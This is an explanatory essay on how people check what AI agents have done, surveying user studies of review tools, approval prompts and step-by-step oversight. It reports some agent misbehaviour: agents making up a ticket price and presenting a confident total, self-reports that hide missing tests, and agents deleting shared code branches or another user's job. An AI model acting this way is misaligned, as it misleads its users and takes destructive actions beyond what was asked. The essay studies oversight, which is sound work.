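# How people check what AI agents have done, and how checking shapes oversight and feedback

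## What there is to check when an agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. People use agents to fix software, book travel, buy supplies and compile reports, usually without watching every step. When the agent reports that the job is done, somebody has to check whether it did what the user asked, by acceptable means and without unwanted effects. This checking is also called verification. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given person can do it, so it depends on the person as well as the work. A programmer may need a minute to judge a ten-line code change that a shop owner could not judge at all.

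Researchers have built agents for decades, but the earlier ones mostly took structured inputs and gave structured outputs. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) notes that today's agents run on large generative models, which accept requests in ordinary language and can behave differently from one run to the next. They can also call tools that change things outside the conversation. A user can therefore ask for almost anything, and the agent may do it in a way that nobody anticipated.

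### One bug and several ways to get it wrong

In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent might misread the goal, for instance by missing the requirement that older programs relying on the code keep working. It might follow an incomplete plan, changing the source code but neglecting the test cases that check it automatically. It might write a fix that introduces a security flaw, or one so convoluted that it takes a long time to review. Or it might cause an unwanted side effect, such as removing an unrelated feature.

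In each of these cases the original bug may be gone, but a user who runs the program once and sees no crash has learnt very little else. The convoluted fix differs from the others because the code may work perfectly well, but nobody can easily tell whether it does.

A run like this can leave three records, and they differ in who writes them. Suppose the bug is a function that crashes when it opens an empty file.

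- The action log is the record of tool calls kept by the software around the agent. The agent does not write it. Here it would hold each search, each file the agent opened, the exact lines it changed, and the test command with its output.
- The trace is what the interface shows the user of the run: steps, the agent's descriptions of them, screenshots and summaries. Here it might be a dozen lines along the lines of "Located the faulty function" and "Ran the tests", some of which open onto more detail.
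- The self-report is the agent's own closing message about what it did and what resulted, perhaps "I fixed the crash on empty files, and all tests pass."

That message could be entirely true and the work still poor. If the agent never added a test for empty files, the old tests pass because none of them touches the bug. A reader could confirm this from the log, which would contain no edit to any test file, and would also find the deletion of the unrelated feature there. The log helps much less with backward compatibility. Each tool call may be correct, and the fault appears only when someone compares the result with a requirement that perhaps nobody wrote down. So even a complete log is not enough to check the work. Traces are also laborious to read, and self-reports usually contain little.

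### Evidence of having been understood

The missed requirement is a version of an ordinary problem in conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share, and "grounding" for adding to it. In one exchange they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he confirms, and then she says no. On their account, he had presented his question when he finished the sentence, but he had not managed to ask it until she gave evidence of understanding it. At that point it became part of their common ground.

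Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of signs of trouble. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention. How much they want depends on what is at stake, because the standard is understanding "sufficient for current purposes". When one speaker reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it and waits for a yes, which people don't do in small talk. People also try to keep down the total effort that both sides spend to reach understanding.

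Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the idea to machines. In her example, Don wants to copy two files into a directory named "public" for his supervisor. He types a command for each file, and each time the computer returns only a prompt. But he has forgotten to create the directory, so the computer writes the first file under the name "public" and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are valid, so the computer reports no error, and only Don could know that the result is wrong. People who have had this happen learn to list a directory's contents after copying anything. Brennan describes this habit as grounding with an uncooperative operating system.

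She proposed that the system provide evidence of success as well as failure, at points where the user could still act on it. She and a colleague set out eight states that a system can be in with respect to a command, from not attending at all up to intending, acting and reporting. They included the last three because the user is delegating, and a system can interpret the words correctly but then choose the wrong action, or attempt the right action and fail. The system should ask for confirmation before a risky command, and confirm less when recent commands have gone well, since confirming everything is tiresome. The equivalent for an agent is an approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user to allow a plan or an action before it goes ahead.

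Bansal and colleagues apply the term "common ground" to people and agents. They mean an operational alignment that does not require the agent to understand as a person does, a sense they credit to Brennan. But a footnote in Brennan's own chapter reserves the term for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and proposes "shared context" for computers. The operational sense is the workable one for agents. In this sense, common ground is what the user and agent can both take as understood about the goal, the plan and the current state of the work, with no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

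### What carries over from human teams

Where a misheard word can hurt someone, teams repeat information back, as with the book number, in a drill called closed-loop communication. In the American Hospital Association's *Closed-Loop Communication*, a training module for care teams, the sender orders a drug or a test, the receiver repeats the order back and the sender verifies it. *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviews about twenty years of research and counts closed-loop communication among the mechanisms that hold teams together. The paper's direct evidence for it is modest. It cites a 1973 study in which teams trained in communication tended to perform better, which supports communication training in general more than this drill.

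The reading back is easy to apply to agents. Before editing a file, an agent can write that it will stop the crash on empty files without changing how existing programs call the function, and the user can confirm or correct this. The user could then catch the missed requirement before any work is wasted, provided they notice that the agent's statement omits it.

But the loop confirms only that the message got through. A nurse who repeats the right dose can still draw up the wrong one, and an agent that restates a requirement can still write code that breaks it. Salas and colleagues treat watching teammates' work separately, as mutual performance monitoring, and attach conditions to it. The watcher needs to know what the other person is supposed to be doing, which is an obstacle for a user who can't read code. The team also needs enough trust that people don't take monitoring as spying. A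 user has little need to worry about offending an agent. But while colleagues catch each other's slips, the user of an agent, much like Don with his files, does most of the checking alone.

### Before, during and after the run

Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges in communication between people and agents. Five concern what the agent must tell the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects there were, and whether it met the goal. Three concern what the user must tell the agent: the goal, the preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. The other four apply throughout and are helping the user verify what the agent does, behaving consistently, choosing a suitable level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to consider.

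For checking a particular run, four of the agent's items matter most. In the bug fix they come out like this.

| When | What there is to check | Questions for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The plan | Does it include a test for empty files? Will older programs still work? |
| During | Current actions | Is the agent editing files unrelated to the crash? |
| After | Side effects | Has any feature disappeared? Did the agent install or delete anything? |
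| After | Whether the goal was met | Does the function handle an empty file, and is the new code safe? |

The plan is the easiest thing to change, and for some actions it is the only thing worth checking. In one scenario, an agent clearing old data off a server deletes project documents that the user had meant to look through first, and the user may not be able to recover them. Bansal and colleagues therefore want agents to ask before taking actions that are costly, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps to go ahead otherwise. They also warn against sending too many updates. In their example, a social media agent sends dozens a day, and the user misses the important one, about a post moved to coincide with a sensitive event.

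The second row still matters when the plan is sound. An agent buying office supplies may have a sensible plan and then find that the cheapest shop cannot deliver until next month. An agent booking a holiday within a budget might reason, in a few steps, that it should email the user's boss to ask for a raise. Such problems are harder to watch for when the agent takes hundreds of actions, acts in fractions of a second or runs several steps in parallel.

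Side effects need their own check because an agent can complete its task and still cause them. For example, it might book a flight but also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better fare. Checking whether the agent met the goal is fairly easy when the task was to fix a crash on an empty file, but harder when it was to write a 100-page survey of research literature. The user would have to check that the references exist, that the summaries are fair, and that nothing important is missing. If a certain author's papers are absent, the user would need to find out whether the agent searched everywhere it should have. Bansal and colleagues suggest linking each statement to its source and providing an overview of the run that the user can open up for detail.

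How much a check tells a user also depends on whether the agent behaves consistently. In another of their examples, an agent proves a theorem twice but runs the proof through a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, only the second time. A user who concluded from the second run that the agent always verifies its proofs would be wrong.

### What goes wrong without checking

Bansal and colleagues argue that users need an easy way to verify an agent's behaviour. Without one, a user may be unable to steer the agent away from serious mistakes. The user will not form an accurate mental model of what the agent can do, how it behaves and where it fails, or be able to give feedback that improves later work. They also warn of overreliance, which in its simplest form is accepting an agent's work when it is wrong.

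In the bug fix, for example, a user who doesn't know that the agent is deleting a feature has no reason to stop it. If the user then reads "all tests pass" and checks nothing else, they will count the run as a success and may give the agent a harder task next. They also won't tell the agent to add tests next time, because they never found out that tests were missing.

This is still an argument, however, as the researchers ran no experiment on what happens to users who can't check. They drew the twelve challenges from their experience of building agents and from earlier literature. To support the claim about verification, they cite an article on AI advice to human decision-makers and a 1980 study of six-person groups solving problems together. Most of their examples are invented scenarios, but a few are real. ChatGPT plotted simulated data when asked to chart a well-known dataset of leaves,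 and it returned two papers when asked for those citing a work with a few hundred citations. Those runs are from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems may not repeat them. They show that such failures happened, but not what a user who missed them would go on to believe or do.

The claim is also probably too strong as worded. A user who checks nothing can still learn that a fix was bad when customers complain that the program has stopped working. The user then knows something about the agent and has grounds for feedback, but only after the bad fix has done damage. The benefit of easier checking over relying on such complaints needs to be measured.

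There are four main views on how to check an agent's work. The most familiar is that the user should examine the result and the trace after the agent finishes. The second is that the user should take part while the agent works, settling the plan with it and deciding on important actions as they come up. The third is that a monitor, which is software and often another AI model, should go through the work first and point out what a person should look at. The fourth is that the organisations that build and deploy agents should be responsible for checking, so that it isn't left to each user alone.

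## Checking the work after the agent has finished

People delegate a job to an agent mostly so that they can stop thinking about it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) uses this to argue for reviewing the work after the run. Users can often do the task well themselves, but they delegate it because it is tedious, repetitive or slow. Watching the agent work or repeatedly answering its questions is tedious too. Checking at the end lets users choose when to look and skip the check when little is at stake.

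People who try agents seem to want to check the work after the agent has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an hour with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Eight of them wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review, largely because it was slow. Most of them had in mind using it to gather information. Checking at the end is early enough for that, because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but it may be too late when an agent deletes files or spends money.

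Some review at the end is also hard to avoid, because people don't know everything they want at the start. Several participants changed their request once they saw what was on a menu. One noticed the agent had found five tuna recipes out of six and decided five was enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect users to keep reviewing results even as models improve, since only the user can say what is good enough.

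All of this assumes that the review is quick and catches errors. If checking takes as long as doing the task, delegating it saves no time. If the check misses an error, the user has spent time reviewing and still has a wrong answer.

### Finding the pages that an answer rests on

HANSEL is a tool for checking web agents. In one task that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. It correctly applied the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. It still returned an apartment, as it would have after a correct search.

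The usual ways of showing what an agent did don't help much with an error like this. The full list of steps is long. A written summary may leave out the step that went wrong or describe it inaccurately. A link to the source may open the site without the agent's filters and search terms, so the user has to set them up again. A screenshot keeps the filters, but the user can't click on anything in it.

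Two of the researchers went through 96 runs on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to see how much of a run a reviewer needs. They marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. About 25% of the steps qualified (297 of 1,177), or roughly three of the twelve steps in an average run. The rest were things like loading home pages, scrolling, hitting login screens and following searches that the agent later gave up. The models behind these runs solved only about 40% of the benchmark tasks, and newer agents that work for longer may produce a different proportion of useful steps.

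HANSEL tries to give the user only the useful part, in a form that they can work with:

1. It puts the log into a standard form. One agent framework records a run as a tree of nested operations and another as a plain list. HANSEL turns either into a sequence of steps, each with what the agent observed, what it reasoned, what action it took and the address of the page it was on. Consecutive steps at the same address count as one page visit.
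2. A language model (GPT-5.4 in the study) reads the user's question, the agent's answer and the standardised steps, and picks out the pages that the answer rests on. For each page it quotes what the user should look at, such as a search term, a selected filter or a price. Its instructions tell it to leave out abandoned plans and blocked pages.
3. HANSEL opens each of these pages as a live web page inside its own window. It replays the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling, which restores the filters and searches, and highlights the quoted text in red.
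4. The user inspects the pages and can act on them. In the Detroit example, the user can see that the location is wrong and change it on the spot, with the student filter and the price sorting still in place.

The language model decides what to show, but it doesn't judge whether the agent was right. That is left to the user.

To test the model's selection, Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own labels on the same 96 runs. Of the pages the model picked, 80.2% were ones the researchers had marked as evidence (precision), and it found 86.3% of all the pages they had marked (recall). Across all the runs, users would have 227 pages to look at instead of 497. These figures imply that about 45 of the 227 were unnecessary and that 29 pages that belonged in the selection were missing. The missing pages are the bigger worry, because an unnecessary page takes a few seconds to check, but a user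 who sees a tidy set of evidence has little reason to suspect that something is absent.

Better extraction would not entirely fix this, because the labelling rules exclude information that the agent saw but left out of its answer. If the agent scrolled past a cheaper apartment and ignored it, the page listing that apartment might not count as evidence. A site that the agent never visited can't appear either. HANSEL does handle one kind of omission well. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from what its model already knew. HANSEL had no evidence pages to show, which should make a user suspicious.

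### What HANSEL did for speed and for accuracy

Fourteen people then tried the tool. Half came from computing or engineering, and eight said they did not use agent mode in AI tools. Each checked eight finished runs, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat interface that gave the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both also offered the full list of steps. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to accept the answer or submit a better one, and could search the web.

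Participants were clearly faster with HANSEL, averaging 130 seconds on the tasks they got right, against 168 with the ordinary interface. They also rated the effort lower. Screen recordings show that this was because people using the ordinary interface often redid the task in a separate browser, and one participant copied the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. With HANSEL, they completed half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving the tool.

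The accuracy result is much weaker. Participants submitted the right answer in 82.1% of trials with HANSEL (46 of 56) and 75.0% without it (42 of 56). When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 67.9% of trials with HANSEL (19 of 28) and 60.7% without it (17 of 28). So even with HANSEL, participants submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the trials where the agent was wrong.

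The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant (p = .29), so a gap of this size would appear fairly often even if the tool made no difference. HANSEL may still affect accuracy. A rough calculation from the published estimate suggests the results are compatible with anything from nearly halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by seven. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82% would take roughly 500 trials with each interface.

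Participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a clearer increase than the one in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without looking closely at whether those steps were right. Participants probably checked more carefully than they would have at home, because a researcher had asked them for correct answers and was watching them throughout.

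### Ten wrong answers about aquarium tickets

One task in the Magentic-UI study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in the year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong, even though the task seemed to require only looking up a few prices and doing some arithmetic.

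The agent's most common fault was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. It did this in six attempts. Participants noticed in only three of them, and none of those three led to the right answer.

Other problems were harder to see. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent seems to have made whichever assumption the website made easiest. It consistently left the residency box unticked on the aquarium's site, but consistently assumed that the family were residents on the site of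 the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked these attempts leniently, counting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. Participants also had more control than someone returning to a finished run, because Magentic-UI let them edit the plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. However, they ran three tasks at once, which is roughly how people expect to use such agents.

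Participants could check the agent's trace, but most found it long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and went further only if something seemed off. Some had doubts but did not pursue them. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. Participants who read the trace could still miss errors. During a pizza order, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

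### Showing the process or showing the outcome

Because an agent's full trace can be too long to read, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter versions and tested them with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. This time the runs were already finished, and participants only had to judge whether the answer was right. The researchers made each display by hand, so they tested the designs but not software that could produce them.

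The flowchart focused on the process, showing the agent's main actions in order as boxes that opened screenshots when clicked. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that also opened screenshots. The checklist, which the researchers called a specification, focused on the outcome. It listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions the agent had made. If the task was to price a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched only Fridays.

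| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is only suggestive because the displays were tested on different tasks. Each had its own three, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so a single obvious error among the checklist's tasks could account for much of its lead. People also spent about a third longer on the checklist, and they might catch more errors with any display if they spent longer on it.

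Participants' explanations of their decisions are more useful than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A sensible process can look the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. For the aquarium, a sensible process is to find the ticket and pass prices, multiply the tickets by four visits and subtract. An agent could produce this flowchart whether it found every price or made one up. The flowchart shows that the agent approached the task sensibly, but it barely helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It does help them find faults in the plan itself. One participant caught an error because the task depended on reviews by people with children, and no step checked whether a reviewer had a child.

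Reviewers also tend to compare the agent's process with what they would have done. One said they would double-check the work if the agent took a different path from theirs. This is a decent rule, but it doesn't catch mistakes the reviewer would have made too. For example, someone who wouldn't have thought of resident discounts has no reason to notice that a flowchart leaves them out.

Evidence on the screen could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of.

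The checklist avoids some of this by directing attention to the requirements the answer has to meet. Participants particularly liked its list of assumptions, which two of them used to find errors. One ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays made the results seem more certain than they were. But the checklist also left people confused and wanting to know how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the original trace eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant found the checklist so unintuitive that they mostly checked the whole trace themselves.

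### Joining the checklist to the trace

In the third study, the researchers tested a design meant to provide both. It kept the full trace and added a checklist beside it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces, which they had not done for the three displays.

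Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old interface to 77.1% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The new design was meant to expose the agent's errors, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people rejected with the old interface but accepted with the new one. This is a real benefit if it holds up, because rejecting good work wastes time.

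When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. With 13 such cases on each side of the comparison, the data are also compatible with no difference in speed.

Worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer as right, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the original. Each average comes from 11 judgements, and the confidence interval for the effect (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from almost nothing to very large, so the exact size is unreliable. Still, HANSEL, a different tool tested with different participants, also raised confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

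The green ticks may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick beside it. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look completely certain of everything. Participants also often checked the parts where an error would be easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere, even though correct arithmetic on an invented price still gives a wrong total.

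Twelve participants are enough to show that a problem exists, but too few to measure how often it occurs or to rank interfaces that differ by two or three answers. If three out of six experienced users overlook an invented price, other users will sometimes overlook one too, and the participants' comments give a good idea of how it happens. All the participants in these three studies worked at a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents, so people with less experience might well do worse. The small number of tasks limits the findings just as much. The final study contained only four different wrong answers, so even a thousand people judging them would reveal little about other kinds of error.

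### Why explanations often fail to help

Researchers had already found this problem in much larger experiments with AI systems that only advise the person making the decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

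On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks, even when human experts wrote them.

The average combines two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong on the beer reviews and law school questions. The book reviews were a partial exception, where people who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal, Wu and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few, participants learnt to rely on the AI less.

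In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that explanations can fail to help because people rarely work through each one. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If this is right, a better explanation won't help much unless something gets people to think about it.

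They tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, to make them think first, had to either ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

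When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation right away followed the suggestion 64% of the time. Designs that made people think first reduced this overreliance to 48%. But people with no AI did best on these questions, choosing the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had to think first and 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation right away. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs that made people think first had no significant advantage over ordinary explanations.

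However, participants found these designs more complex, and the benefit was greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chose its interface by asking users which they preferred could easily end up with one that makes them worse at catching errors.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a simpler theory, that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but the user still has to read the review to find out whether it was positive. A user who sees "Highland Park" in the location box on the apartment site, however, knows at once that the agent searched in the wrong place. By this test, a good aid for checking the aquarium task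 is the page that should contain the youth price, rather than a flowchart of the task. Fok and Weld also believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. An agent's claim to have found the cheapest option is often hard to verify. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is more hopeful. It treats overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task took a lot of effort to do unaided. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied too much on the AI again. Paying people more for correct answers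 also reduced overreliance. This suggests that the earlier explanations may have failed because using them was hardly easier than doing the task. Reading a short beer review takes a few seconds, but repeating a twelve-step web search takes minutes, so a good shortcut should be more useful to someone checking an agent.

HANSEL is an attempt at such a shortcut. It makes checking easier, and its users see the agent's answer first. Zhang and colleagues present it as a move from passive reading to active inspection, and cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as a reason to expect it to help. That experiment gives only loose support, because its designs reduced overreliance by making people do more work, mostly before they saw the AI's suggestion. HANSEL fits better with the argument from effort, which implies that people will check more when checking is easier. People did check faster with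 HANSEL, but 19 right answers against 17, on tasks where the agent had failed, is too small a difference to show whether they also checked better.

The two approaches could be combined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might flag uncertain steps, or prompt users to inspect particular evidence before they accept an answer. This might work, but it would demand more attention from people who had delegated the task to save attention. The meal experiment suggests that many of them would not enjoy it.

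## Taking part in decisions while the agent works

When someone reviews a finished run, the agent has already made every decision in it. Suppose an agent building a spreadsheet reads prices from the wrong column in its second step, making every total that depends on them wrong. The user could fix this with one instruction if they saw the second step. With only the finished sheet, they might not notice the error because the numbers look plausible, and if they did suspect one, they would have to work backwards to find it.

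Some actions also can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A review the next morning might find such mistakes, but it might not be possible to recover anything that was deleted.

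Users also decide what they want while the agent works. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) describes an agent that sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Participants found it hard to say whether this was a mistake. If the agent had asked, they could have chosen between the two hotels themselves.

### From the plan to the steering wheel

Some users already combine several ways of staying in control of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. Magentic-UI, the interface from the aquarium study, supports most of these practices.

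Users can first take part when the agent presents its plan. Magentic-UI shows a written plan that the user can edit or reject before the agent does anything, and changing a line of text takes very little effort. But a plan leaves out the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. The invented price in the aquarium task was such an error.

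An approval prompt comes later and covers a single action, such as running a command or paying for a basket of shopping. It can show the exact command, and the agent can't take the action until the user agrees. But the user sees only one action at a time, and a long run may contain hundreds.

A user watching an agent live can in principle see everything it does, but only while paying attention. Many interfaces show the agent's written plan beside the screen it is operating. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants using this layout had to divide their attention between the two. They concentrated on working out what the agent was doing, which made them more likely to miss manipulative designs on the web page. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users could describe having overseen an agent less closely, but might not recognise it while it was happening.

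Taking over means the user operates the browser or edits the file directly. Zhou and colleagues tested nine agent systems and found that agents mostly handed over control when they were stuck, such as at a login page, and rarely to ask whether the work so far was right. Users could sometimes take control without being asked, but six of eight participants in a first study said this left them unsure when to check. Taking over still suits small repairs. In two cases, participants downloaded the agent's file and corrected it themselves instead of having the agent redo the work.

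The last mechanism splits the work into steps that the user can inspect and change before the agent continues. It requires the most from the user, and its supporters make the strongest claims for it.

### PISTA and the case for taking part

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that runs inside Microsoft Excel. PISTA stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations so that the user doesn't have to approve each one.

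Before starting, PISTA lists decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. Each time it stops, it explains what it did and why, and shows the formula, its input cells and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of 500 results. The user can ask a question or change only that step. If the change affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original so that the user can compare the two.

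The design came from a study of eight people, most of whom used spreadsheets every day. They spent 15 minutes using an early version to work out restocking costs for a food warehouse. It paused at each step and highlighted the cells it had changed. They liked the steps, but four complained that they couldn't see the calculations behind the values, and five hesitated to change anything because they couldn't predict how it would affect later steps. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question. Evidently, people can be present when an agent makes a decision and still not know whether it is wrong.

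Sabouri and colleagues then compared the finished PISTA with a baseline agent. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and one with the baseline. One task was to calculate prices with a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour-code the results. The other was to weight revenue by probabilities stored on another sheet, total it by priority and remove duplicates that differed only in capital letters. Each task had five scored parts.

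| Measure | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Participants also needed fewer prompts with PISTA than with the baseline, which averaged 4.00, although the paper gives two different averages for PISTA (3.18 and 2.19). They rated PISTA as more helpful and easier to follow, and twelve of the sixteen felt more ownership of the result.

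Sabouri and colleagues conclude from this that meaningful oversight of agents in knowledge work requires active participation in decisions, rather than better tools for reviewing the work afterwards. Their experiment can't show that, because the baseline, which was PISTA with its features removed, had no good tools for this kind of review. It made all its changes at once and wrote a summary, so participants had no step-by-step explanations, no display of the formulas and no way to change one step without prompting again.

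Testing the claim would require a third version that runs without stopping and then lets users review the same steps, formulas and branches at the end. Everything in these tasks could be undone, so users might do just as well with that version. PISTA's comparison shows only that people prefer an agent they can follow to one that just gives them a summary.

The finding that participants caught errors they would otherwise have missed has a similar weakness, because it rests largely on what participants said. The count of issues also includes those the tool detected. The richer explanations are better evidence of understanding, but PISTA had just shown its users the reason and formula for each step, so they had more to repeat. Baseline users talked mainly about errors.

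PISTA did increase trust. One participant said they trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as earned, because users had watched the work as it progressed. But participants finished only about half of each task with either agent, so it is unclear what justified checking less. The two review tools in the previous section also raised confidence without clearly raising accuracy.

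Other evidence for involving users has the same gap. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, as finding that agents perform better with a person involved than on their own. This is a good reason to involve someone, but an agent working alone also has no reviewer at the end, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the person should step in during the work or after it.

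### Editing good plans and bad ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people's involvement in an agent's plan separately from their involvement in its actions. It analysed data from 248 people who did six everyday tasks online with an agent in a simulated environment. One group left everything to the agent, a second could edit its plan, a third could approve or change each action, and a fourth could do both. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws.

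| Task | Agent alone | User edits plan | User approves actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of tasks that ended correctly. Involving users made no significant difference across the six tasks combined, and the results for each task show why.

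In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step of its plan. It could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The agent could complete the task correctly only if the user split the step, so being able to edit the plan helped, although nearly nine in ten still failed. In the alarm task, the plan needed no fixes, and people who edited it made it worse on average.

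The plan for the trip was good, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Approving each action helped, but more than three quarters of the trips still came out wrong.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and counted an answer as right if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about half the time, because people mostly trusted whatever plan they saw. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of participants judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly. Letting participants edit the plans didn't change this.

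Taking part was also tiring. Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving actions increased effort.

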